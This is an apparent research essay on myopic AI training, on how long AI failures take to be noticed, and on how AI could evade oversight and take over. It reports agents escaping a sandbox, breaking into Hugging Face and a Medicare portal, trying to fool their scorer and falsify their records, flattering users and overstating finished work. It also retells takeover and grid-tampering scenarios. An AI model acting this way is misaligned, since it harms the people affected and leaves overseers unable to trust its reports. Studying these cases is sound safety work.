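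*MONA* recommends better monitoring first, rather than using its method on today's systems, because people can probably still find and fix these systems' reward hacking before it does catastrophic harm. The method's benefits might outweigh its drawbacks sooner when developers can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all.

### Short-sighted training does not guarantee a short-sighted model

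MONA changes which actions training rewards, but it doesn't determine why the model takes them. Two models might both keep the complete log, one to get approval for this step and the other to be trusted with something bigger next year. If the reviewers give both the same score, MONA does not favour the first. *MONA* states that it removes an incentive without guaranteeing what the model will do, and that a model may have picked up a harmful character elsewhere in its training.

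Filan put to Lindner an example that Richard Ngo gave in 2020. In it, an AI writes a book one paragraph at a time, and a reviewer judges the opening paragraph by imagining how the book will continue. The imagined book contains pro-AI propaganda, but the reviewer approves the paragraph anyway, either because the propaganda persuades them or because they expect the book to sell. This rewards the first step of a long plan to manipulate people. Lindner accepted that such a plan could score well, but he thought training was unlikely to produce it unless the model was already planning that far ahead.

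Judging each step in advance might not avoid the problem. In the version that Byrnes examines in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, the AI thinks without access to the outside world, then proposes a step. Reviewers check a small share of the proposals before anyone carries them out, and training on each review adjusts only the thinking that led to that proposal. The AI might think for five hours without anyone seeing its reasoning and then suggest sending an email. Byrnes points out that training would reward whatever made those five hours productive, including planning ahead, inventing strategies, noticing its own confusion and predicting what the reviewers will like. An AI that also had a long-term goal could use all these skills to pursue it.

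Byrnes nevertheless thinks the method solves a narrower problem. Without it, an AI might gain a little money or influence that it shouldn't have, do better at its task as a result, and learn to take more each time because nobody notices. Judging proposals before anyone acts on them prevents this, because training never rewards the AI for what it gained. The AI may still learn to make its proposals look better than they are, but Byrnes accepts that this is much less dangerous than learning to seize power.

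Byrnes and Karnofsky disagree about how much danger remains. Karnofsky thinks an AI trained this way is noticeably less likely to become dangerous through an accidental long-term goal than one trained with rewards for unintended results. Byrnes considers accidental goals a massive problem that the method leaves unsolved. If he is right, a scheming AI could earn approval by proposing sensible steps while waiting for a chance to act without review.

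## How long recorded failures took to notice

The dates of several real failures were recorded, so some of their detection lags can be compared. One failure can have more than one lag, because the developer, the people affected and the public may find out weeks or months apart. Little can be learned from the dates alone about what the AI was trying to achieve. In some cases the developer has also described the feedback used in training or let outsiders read the model's reasoning, but in others the only evidence is the AI's behaviour.

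### A chatbot that flattered its users

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread user complaints before the reversal, including reports that the model had supported delusions.

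OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks that this reward and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. A few days before giving this explanation, it admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The short-term training signal is well documented, but the model's goal is not. GPT-4o may have been seeking approval for its current answer, or it may just have picked up a habit of agreeing.

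OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The new version did well on the standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. Those signals included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback OpenAI had just added to training, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on them. Ratings given before the outcome was known had a similar weakness in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop.

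The update was easy to catch once it was out because users could see the flattery and remember how ChatGPT had answered the week before, and about 500 million people were using it every week. If each of a dozen updates had made the model slightly more flattering, users would have had no sudden change to notice. OpenAI's accounts don't include a count of the people who acted on bad advice during those few days, so the quick reversal doesn't show that the harm was small.

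OpenAI planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which means evaluating models over a longer period. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to hold back future releases when testers had doubts, even if the metrics showed no problem. That last change is the one most likely to have prevented this release, because testers already had doubts about it.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

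In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, meaning each copy could use a computer and work on its own, often for days. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

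Hugging Face found the intrusion first. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July. It did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data.

OpenAI's August technical report explains how the company worked out that the attackers were its own agents. On 19 July, an alert flagged agents breaking into OpenAI's internal systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July the two companies realised they were probably looking at the same incident. The alert had nothing to do with the attack on Hugging Face, so if the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the connection.

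By the time Hugging Face shut the agents out, they had run code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets, gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

OpenAI took nine days to notice the break-in, but agents had been doing similar things inside its own research systems for two months.

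| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What people at OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Tried to reach the internet during training, and began leaving each other notes in a shared store of software packages | OpenAI's report mentions nobody noticing |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | At about this time, an internal team saw some of the notes and some forbidden internet access |
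| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the store | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to the security test but advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Used the store so heavily that it failed | Staff discovered the break-in, shut the store down and blocked the route the agents had used |
| 7–9 July | Found new ways to exchange notes and reach the internet after OpenAI restarted the tests | Nothing until the alert of 19 July |

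The first forbidden attempt came 18 days before an internal team saw related activity, 50 days before staff considered whether to stop the test, and 73 days before OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach. The detection lag could be any of these, depending on who was "able to respond". The staff on duty on 27 June could presumably have stopped the test, but they didn't know where it was heading. OpenAI says that even in early July, the significance of the agents' notes wasn't apparent to the leaders responsible for handling incidents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company missed or failed to act on.

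### What the agents were trying to do

Early reports suggested that the agents were trying to steal the answers. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions to pass the test, and OpenAI's technical report gives much the same explanation.

METR, a research organisation that studies the abilities and risks of AI systems, reached a somewhat different conclusion after two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

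Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to do in the intended way. To pass, an agent had to submit a "flag", data proving that it had broken into the target program. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the research paper that introduced the test, and they believed that the scorer would also check the record of their work and reject any flag obtained improperly. They therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face in the hope of finding material that showed how it worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated.

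METR used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of other agents' work. The main motive appeared to be understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully and thinks the two motives were often hard to separate. The early reports therefore probably had some basis but were incomplete.

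Much of this looks like the work of an AI with a myopic objective. At least a fifth of the agents whose records METR read were interested in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7% managed to falsify some of it, though the falsifications METR found were all small and obvious trials. This is measurement tampering, aimed at the automatic scorer. The agents very rarely reasoned about hiding anything from people, and they openly wrote down their plans to deceive. An AI that cared about being trusted next year would have had good reason to worry about who might read its reasoning later. METR also called the agents' attempts to evade security checks "fairly myopic", because they dealt only with whatever was blocking the next move.

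Other evidence doesn't fit a model that wants only a high score on its own episode. Some agents agreed to experiments that could ruin their own attempts so that others could learn from the result. One of them, with much of its working allowance left, decided that its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero" because it expected the scorer to reject its attempt anyway. A pure reward seeker could have made that choice because it had nothing to lose, but the experiment wouldn't have raised its reward. Other agents arranged to send back information about the scorer after they had finished, and described this as altruistic. OpenAI suspects that the models had learned to cooperate from training in which groups of agents worked together. A model that wanted rewards for all its copies might act the same way. The short-term goal in this incident is therefore inferred from the agents' reasoning,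 and is probably only part of the explanation.

OpenAI also found that ordinary scoring had encouraged this sort of behaviour in earlier training. It had told one agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into the system where the original was stored, copied it and received a positive score, so training reinforced what it had done. Cheating and attempts to probe and exploit the surrounding computer systems both became more common over the training runs that led to the incident. This is very close to what Christiano fears from outcome-based feedback. OpenAI found these cases only by going back over the reasoning that models had written during training.

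OpenAI also found that an agent allowed to reason for longer was more likely to explore beyond its permitted area and eventually join in the exchange of notes. Impossible tasks had a strong effect too. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22% of the 898 tasks in the test, but 93% of those that the agents discussed with each other.

METR's findings have some important limits. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could study, leaving out May and everything after 13 July. It could also remove confidential details from their report, though METR says that these removals did not affect its conclusions. Many of the records ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators relied on AI to read them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have.

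### The Medicare portal and other late discoveries

On 18 June 2026, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent was looking for figures on public spending on medicines on a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. When the website blocked its access to certain information, the agent got around the block and opened files that were not public, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

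OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August, while reviewing its models' past behaviour after the Hugging Face incident. It had therefore taken between six and eleven weeks to notice. It told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the intrusion, by emailing a public address for reporting security problems. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the further delay to "validating and investigating the facts". The public learned of the intrusion two weeks after that. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays within the government as well.

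The Australian government's systems had not detected the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into why. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The agent had seen aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

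The harm was small because of what the website contained, not because anybody stepped in, and the same delay could have mattered far more if the portal had held patients' records. The agent's goal is also unclear. It may have been trying only to finish its task, which would fit what OpenAI has said about models trying to look up answers, but OpenAI hasn't published the agent's reasoning. There is also no sign that the agent tried to hide, so an intrusion can evidently go unnoticed for weeks without concealment if nobody is watching where it happens.

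Anthropic made a similar disclosure in July. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the company said its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly. The earliest incident was in April, at least three months before the public learned of it.

### Years of argument over social media feeds

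Recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos that each person sees, have a much longer record. In January 2018, Facebook announced that it would rank posts to encourage "meaningful social interactions". In practice, this favoured posts that its models predicted people would comment on, react to or share. The objective was public from the start. It was also short-term, because it concerned how people would respond soon after seeing a post.

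By 2019, about a year after Facebook introduced the new ranking, its researchers had heard from political parties in Europe that the ranking pushed them towards more negative posts. The public learned of this in September 2021, more than three and a half years after the ranking's introduction, when the *Wall Street Journal* published internal documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had copied. Facebook denied that its ranking was responsible for political division.

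Experiments didn't settle the matter. Facebook's parent company ran a set of studies with academics around the 2020 US election, and the first results came out in 2023. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues studied 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users, and gave some of them a feed that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, these people spent much less time on the platforms and saw more material from untrustworthy sources. Those on Facebook also saw less uncivil language. Their political attitudes and knowledge did not change significantly on either platform.

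In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues studied 23,377 Facebook users and reduced the content some of them saw from like-minded sources by about a third. They found no measurable effect on polarisation or on any of the other attitudes they had planned to test.

These large, careful experiments are good evidence that changing one person's feed for three months does little to that person's politics. They are weaker evidence about the complaint in Facebook's internal documents that parties had changed what they wrote. A party writes the same posts for everybody, so if the ranking had made politics nastier, people on both kinds of feed would have been affected, and comparing them would not have shown the effect.

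A more recent experiment did find an effect. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues rearranged the feeds of 1,256 users of X for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. People who saw fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party and to democratic norms felt about two points warmer towards that party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more of them felt cooler by a similar amount. This is compatible with the earlier results because the researchers used a different platform and targeted a particular kind of post, but it shows that a conclusion about harm can depend heavily on which change researchers test.

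In the coding example, people don't know that the AI is deleting complaints, but they would recognise the harm if they found out. With Facebook, people knew what the system was designed to achieve and could see the posts it favoured, yet years later they still disagreed about whether it had done serious damage. An honest test would not have helped, because people already knew the objective.

### Unfinished work that looks finished

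Most people who use AI are far more likely to meet an agent that overstates what it has done than one that breaks into another company. Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in METR's investigation, describes many cases of this overstatement in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026). His examples come mostly from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

Greenblatt once gave Opus 4.5 a small research project to reproduce a published paper and run some further tests. It often skipped substantial parts of the work and didn't mention this at the end. On large tasks with vague instructions, it regularly said it had finished when it hadn't, sometimes with a long list of ticked-off achievements. It tended to leave out the difficult parts, where a failure would have been obvious. Opus 4.6 did this less, but Greenblatt still found that work with current models could seem to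 be going well until he later realised that much less had been done than he thought.

These failures often go unnoticed only until someone asks about them. When Greenblatt asked a model whether it had completed all its instructions, its immediate answer was typically that it had not. This is roughly what the case for early detection predicts of an AI whose only goal is to look good when it submits its work. But Greenblatt doubts that the models are pursuing any such coherent goal. He suspects they learned a jumble of habits that happened to score well in training because the graders couldn't properly check difficult work.

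A false impression can also last without further effort from the AI that created it. Greenblatt found that when a second AI continued a project, it often failed to mention the first one's cheating, partly because it believed the first AI's write-up. AI reviewers also sometimes accepted work as successful even when he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating it contained. Their opinions could be a poor guide to progress, partly because attempts that cheated achieved less but looked better.

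Greenblatt gave developers about a 70% chance of greatly reducing these particular problems within a year, and about a 45% chance of almost eliminating them. He expected the versions that are easy to notice and measure to improve fairly quickly, because customers dislike them. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks that even experts find hard to judge. If he is right, customer complaints alone will lead developers to fix most of the failures that are noticed quickly, but not those that take a long time to notice.

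These are one researcher's impressions and what he has heard from others. He also uses the models in demanding ways that make such failures more common, so we can't tell from his account how often ordinary users would encounter them.

### Failures missing from the record

The recorded lags run from days to years, but they don't follow the seriousness of the harm.

| Case | Developer knew after | Those affected knew after | Who found it | Harm by then | Was there a short-term goal? |
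|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | About 3 days | Hours to days | Users and OpenAI staff | Nobody has counted it | Documented in the feedback, unknown in the model |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | 9 days, or 73 from the first related attempt | About 2 days | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Agents copied private code and data | Inferred, with some evidence against |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | 6–11 weeks | 12 weeks | OpenAI, in a later review | Agent saw aggregate statistics and file names | Unknown |
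| Facebook ranking change, January 2018 | About a year | More than 3½ years | Facebook's researchers, then a former employee | Disputed | Documented |
| Overselling by Claude models, 2025–26 | Unknown | Minutes, if the user asks | Users | Wasted work and false confidence | Inferred, though Greenblatt doubts a coherent goal |

The table includes only failures that somebody caught. It leaves out any intrusion that nobody has noticed yet, whose detection lag is still growing. The average of these figures would therefore be a misleading estimate of how long people usually take to catch a failure.

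This makes lags look shorter in the record than they are. Suppose people take two years on average to notice a failure, as in the delay model described earlier, and they look back one year after the failures happened. They will have found only 39% of the failures, after five and a half months on average. Someone who saw only those cases would think that people catch failures about four times faster than they do.

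Calculating a detection rate also requires the total number of incidents, including those nobody noticed. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That count doesn't show what share of such incidents people have found, which would be 88% if there were 50 in total and 1% if there were 4,400.

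The recorded delays also depend on how hard people search. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion because the attack on Hugging Face had prompted it to review its models' past behaviour. Without that review, the intrusion might still be unknown, and the record would have one fewer long delay. A company that searches carefully and publishes what it finds will therefore appear to have worse models and slower detection than a company that does neither.

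The failures missing from the record might mostly be trivial, since a disaster is harder to overlook than a skipped test. But they would also include the ones an AI had hidden best, and those that people had seen but blamed on something else. The record doesn't show how many there are of each.

Developers could estimate the detection rate more accurately by planting known failures in an AI's work and counting how many the reviewers find. OpenAI did something similar after the Hugging Face incident, when it gave some of the recorded attacks to the automatic reviewer it offers customers. In preliminary tests, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions. But OpenAI already knew those actions were dangerous, and a reviewer that catches them could still miss a kind of failure that nobody has learned to recognise.

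## Whether the evidence could stay unclear until it is too late

In all the recorded cases, people found the failure while they still controlled the systems involved. A claim associated with Christiano is that this may not always happen, and that even shortly before a catastrophe, informed people could still disagree about whether AI systems were behaving well.

Christiano made a narrower claim in 2021. He asked Filan to imagine an AI worker that wants good performance reviews for the next five years. It has never done anything bad, and anything bad it did would probably come out within those five years. He called it a "complicated empirical question" whether such a worker could still do something really damaging, and he thought the question might stay open "even at the point when you're dead". People could therefore agree about everything the AI had done so far but disagree about what it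 would do if it could take over the reviews. He also acknowledged that the danger might eventually become obvious.

Warning signs might not prevent serious harm. They may not appear, informed people may interpret them differently, or they may be clear but people may not respond well enough.

Christiano expects people to see many failures, but he claims that the evidence could be ambiguous. He also takes seriously the possibility that people will not act on it. A participant in the 2022 debate beneath Barak and Edelman's essay made the bleakest case for inaction. This person found it plausible that an AI could try to take over, fail and kill people in the process, and that the result would be a few days of headlines and some narrow repairs.

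Suppose people initially think there is a 10% chance that their AI systems are dangerous. If an auditor warns about 99% of dangerous systems and 20% of safe ones, a warning raises that chance to 35%. If the auditor instead warns about 95% of safe systems, the chance after a warning is still only about 10%, so people learn almost nothing from it.

Good behaviour can be just as uninformative. Christiano expects an AI that cares only about its reviews to do a lot of useful work, because that is usually the easiest way to get a good review. People would therefore see five successful years whether the AI was honest or would seize control of its reviews if it could.

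Christiano also doubts that earlier failures would settle the matter. People will have fixed each failure they have seen, usually by judging results over a longer period. Any remaining danger will involve a longer period or a more elaborate scheme than anything on record, so people worried about it can point only to failures that resemble it. He told Filan that many people would probably be vaguely concerned but not know what to ask for. Using less AI would be expensive, and each company could argue that if it held back, a worse company would take its place.

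### How little time there might be

In the same interview, Christiano guessed that it would take one to five years to go from AI that doubles human productivity to AI that makes human labour obsolete. He thought Eliezer Yudkowsky, a more pessimistic researcher, might see a good chance that it would take only a month. If Christiano's guess is right, a ten-year evaluation that starts when AI doubles productivity would still be running when human labour becomes obsolete.

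He starts from the price of getting the same work from an AI system, which was halving roughly every year. The falling price matters little while AI does a small share of the world's work. But once AI can replace researchers and other workers, halving its price is like doubling the workforce, and some of the new workers will make AI even cheaper.

In a crude model, human and AI work are interchangeable, an assumption Christiano calls very unrealistic. If AI started out doing as much work as people do, and its output then doubled every year while people's grew by 3% a year, AI would be doing 88% of all work after three years and about 97% after five.

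A business that judged its AI's work after a month could go through sixty rounds of finding faults and retraining in five years. If it waited a year each time, it would get five rounds, and if it waited ten years, none. The business could start its ten-year evaluation earlier, but it would be evaluating a much weaker AI.

Faster change would also expose some failures sooner. A counter that overflows after a billion orders will overflow earlier if the shop takes orders ten times as fast. But a backup that nobody needs until a disk wears out may stay untested for as long as before.

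In his forecast five years ago, Christiano gave only a 5% to 10% chance that within ten years AI would be able to do most human work much faster and begin taking over most jobs. Some people now expect rapid change much sooner. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave about a 30% chance that an AI would build its own successor without human involvement by 2027, and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. The expert panel in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gave a much later median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that such AI arrives this century.

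Both newer forecasts are about when powerful AI will arrive, while Christiano's guess was about how quickly things would change after AI had doubled productivity. If the experts are right, people will have more years to study weaker systems, but change could still be rapid after that doubling.

### A society that keeps improving its checks

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes how the evidence could stay unclear even if people took the problem seriously. In the story, AI systems start running factories, making investments, designing weapons and building other AI systems. At first, people understand what is happening. Later they can't tell why one factory design is better than another, so they judge by results, such as whether investors get paid and whether cities survive in simulated wars.

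Some of these results turn out to be false. An AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report excellent earnings with no revenue behind them. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the messages coming out of it, so everything looks fine.

People respond sensibly by penalising AI systems for any fraud that comes to light later, auditing the auditors, and watching the city by satellite as well as relying on its messages. If someone corrupts the link to one camera, a hundred others still show the same thing. When it looks as though drones could soon steal and kidnap without anyone knowing who sent them, governments bring in rules and surveillance that make attacks traceable. Everyone can see that the cities are safe, though few people understand how the rules work.

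By this stage AI systems are building and running most of the checks, and the systems' only real goal is that nobody ever reports a problem. People still inspect suspicious factories, but they find huge numbers of robots whose purpose they can't work out. Some AI auditors tell them there is no problem. Others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in a way people understand. At first people can tell the real warnings from the bogus ones, but they gradually lose that ability and stop listening.

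People could still shut down all the AI systems and let experts investigate. But a country that did this alone would expect to become militarily irrelevant, and life is improving in every way that people can measure.

After a long period in which the evidence is ambiguous, the checks finally fail together. AI systems break into sensors or destroy them, seize the datacentres, and replace the training data with data that shows perfect results. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, and no report records what happened.

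Multiple checks protect much better against separate faults than against a fault they all share. Suppose each of ten checks has a one-in-ten chance of missing a failure. If the checks are independent, all ten will miss it once in ten billion times. But if there is also a one-in-a-hundred chance that something disables all ten at once, they will miss about one failure in a hundred, and adding ten more checks that the same fault would disable will make almost no difference.

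In this story, people have retrained the AI systems that take control to care about whether anything will look suspicious next year, so their objectives are no longer myopic. The story therefore depends on retraining that makes the systems' goals longer-term, which is the effect Christiano fears, and it is weaker evidence about AI systems whose goals stay short-term.

He didn't present the story as his forecast. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, alignment is somewhat harder than he expects, society handles AI more competently than he expects, and the outcome is worse. He placed the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these. It also assumes that inner alignment, which means getting a system to adopt the goal its training rewards, turns out to be a surprisingly small problem.

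Christiano was a bit sceptical that society would be so competent and united. He thought things might instead become a complete mess much earlier, with AI systems committing fraud and theft everywhere while the means of correcting them broke down. People in that world would have plenty of evidence. He also guessed that it would take three to thirty years to go from a slightly strange world to one that AI has changed beyond recognition, whereas the story imagines about three. He thought a slower change would be much less frightening, mostly because people would have time to solve these problems.

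### Who pays when an AI misbehaves

Edelman doubted that people would overlook the danger for so long. He could imagine everyone else ignoring a few researchers' warnings because business was going well, or most people recognizing the danger while companies kept training on measured results for fear of losing to their competitors. But he thought either situation would require AI systems to hide their tampering almost perfectly, which sounded very difficult even for a superhuman AI. If some damage showed, people would be alarmed, and company leaders would expect the tampering to cost them money.

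The participant who expected inaction replied that something similar was already happening. Researchers had seen many cases of reward hacking, but others could dismiss these as results from toy environments. Each new failure might persuade only a few people. Decades of measurements had not persuaded everyone about climate change either, and this person expected AI to be a harder case because the most convincing evidence would come late, nobody knew how to solve the technical problem, and there was more money to be made.

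Edelman thought the comparison with climate change depended on who is harmed. Climate change is hard to deal with because those who burn fossil fuels bear very little of the harm themselves. He thought that using a misaligned AI would be more like employing a dishonest person or taking secret shortcuts on an engineering project. These put the company at risk, and companies spend a lot of money to avoid them. He was very uncertain about this, but expected decision-makers to act once AI failures hurt people or reduced profits. He thought there was plenty of room for such failures between a toy experiment and an AI takeover, unless AI improved extremely fast.

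His opponent then described how the harm could fall on everyone else. Suppose AI systems at several firms commit accounting fraud. The firms punish the behaviour in training and it stops, so regulators require everyone to use the same training. Recorded failures fall. When another occurs, people assume the method is imperfect but improving. Each firm has cheaply removed its own problem, while the danger from AI systems that have learned to hide their misconduct builds up across the economy. The opponent compared this to the overuse of antibiotics.

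This is a good answer to the argument that concealment would have to be nearly perfect, because in this scenario people can notice the failures and wrongly believe they have fixed them. But it assumes that punishment teaches the systems to hide their failures, and nobody has shown that this is the usual result.

Christiano partly agreed with Edelman. He thought that tampering serious enough to be risky would almost certainly reduce profits, and he didn't expect AI systems to be very good at it until training made them so. But a business can quickly train away any problem common enough to affect its profits. He expected broad agreement that the danger was possible, but "legitimate uncertainty and disagreement" about how large it was. If researchers found a fairly easy technical solution, there was a good chance that businesses would use it. Without one, companies and teams willing to accept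 a superficial fix would gain an advantage over those that weren't.

He expected people to disagree in particular about whether an AI that wants high scores would gain more by doing its job or by joining an irreversible uprising. People could study this by hiring others to attack their systems and seeing how far the attackers got. Experiments could also show whether training had really stopped a model from tampering. But he could easily imagine a real society failing to get clear answers to these questions, let alone agreeing on them.

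His rough guess of 40%, from the same debate, is the chance that measurement tampering becomes a big nuisance and seriously reduces the usefulness of AI, soon enough to be relevant, if developers keep using roughly the methods of 2022. He put the chance of a catastrophe lower, at about 10% to 20%, depending on the exact definition. The 40% is not an estimate of how likely the evidence is to stay unclear, because if tampering made AI noticeably less useful, people would have a lot of evidence of it.

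### Many failures without a shared plan

Edelman also questioned why tampering would cause major problems after AI systems have permanently disempowered people if it had caused none before, unless the systems cooperate or don't care about each other's tampering.

AI systems with short-term goals could bring down a system of oversight without intending to, if each falsified only the records that affected its own score. Similarly, in a bank run, each depositor withdraws money to protect their own savings, and the bank collapses although nobody planned it. Suppose a regulator needs accurate reports from twelve firms to understand an industry. If each firm's AI independently falsifies its report 5% of the time, all twelve reports will be accurate 54% of the time. If each does so 20% of the time, the figure falls to 7%.

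Christiano worried that many AI systems, each with its own task, could all succeed at once by undermining people's evaluations. That would make it harder to use some AI systems to check the others. He told Filan that by default he imagines the world gradually going off the rails. He compared humanity to a very rich person whose instructions somehow never lead to anything, and who can't find out what is happening or whom to hold responsible.

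It is harder to see how short-term failures would make this loss of control last. An AI whose goal is a good score for one hour gains nothing from the regulator's ignorance after that hour. If everyone noticed the confusion, they might be able to switch the systems off, go back to paper records and start again.

The loss could still last if the next hour's systems had the same incentives and kept falsifying the records, if nobody remained who knew how to do the work, or if the confusion had already allowed something irreversible, such as a war. Short-term systems can also work together when that serves their goals, as hundreds of OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face. But an economy full of systems that take whatever helps them within the hour would probably be chaotic, which people would easily notice. A quiet and permanent takeover seems to require at least some AI systems that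 have staying in control as a goal.

### What a theorem about fixed objectives adds

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI will cause a catastrophe unless its objective contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. The paper calls performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, which is set between the value of acting at random and the lower value of a superintelligent AI pursuing a randomly chosen goal. For example, an untrained robot that moves its joints at random will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless, while a superintelligent robot with a randomly chosen goal might rearrange the world into something terrible.

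Let *a* be the threshold, and let *b* be a slightly generous estimate of the value people would get from a capable AI with an arbitrary goal. Let *p* be the best average chance that a capable AI has of bringing about any one particular outcome. To keep the AI's expected performance at or above the threshold, the objective must contain at least

(1/p) × [ a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)) ]

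bits of information about what people want.

Suppose *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.001, so that the part in square brackets is about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the objective needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which designers could easily supply. If *p* is one in 10¹⁵, it needs at least 500 terabytes. The information multiplies in this way because the AI may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the objective has to identify enough alternatives. For an AI that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues think that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designers might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

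The proof depends on several conditions:

- The objective scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them.
- The designers fix the objective before the AI learns about its surroundings.
- The AI then finds the best possible way to satisfy it.
- What people want does not depend on which outcomes the AI can bring about.
- Knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. (A second theorem allows outcomes to form groups of equal value, but the groups must still be independent of each other.)

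A myopic objective can technically meet these conditions, because a score for the first hour is still a score for an outcome, and designers can fix it in advance. But many possible futures begin with the same perfect hour, and an AI that cares only about that hour has no preference among them. The proof breaks such ties with an arbitrary list, so the AI it describes may steer the world towards a bizarre future that it doesn't prefer to the others. A real AI with a perfect score for the hour would have no reason to do this.

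Suppose instead that the outcome is only the hour. A capable AI could bring about one particular hour far more reliably than one particular decade, so *p* would be larger and the objective would need less information. But the theorem would not cover harm after the hour. The theorem is therefore a stronger argument against giving a very capable AI a fixed long-term objective than against giving it a short-term one.

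Christiano's coding AI doesn't fit the conditions very well for two other reasons: the business keeps changing the objective as it finds failures, and the AI is not a perfect planner. Marklund and colleagues leave to future research both objectives that people keep updating and systems that stop learning before release. They also prove that a suitable objective can make an AI useful if designers limit its capabilities by the right amount.

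One of the paper's examples bears on whether people would see the catastrophe coming, which the theorem doesn't address. An AI maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its score depends on having few outages and passing regular simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the AI loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that its software keeps passing the tests. The grid operator sees fewer outages and good test results while a huge blackout becomes more likely. This is the kind of ambiguity Christiano describes, and the AI needs only a short-term goal to produce it. An engineer could still discover the problem by comparing the old and new safety limits.

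### How institutions responded in 2026

The incidents of 2026 provide limited evidence about these arguments. People at OpenAI saw warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face but let the security test continue. They later restarted it after blocking one escape route. This fits the prediction that people will fix the latest failure and continue.

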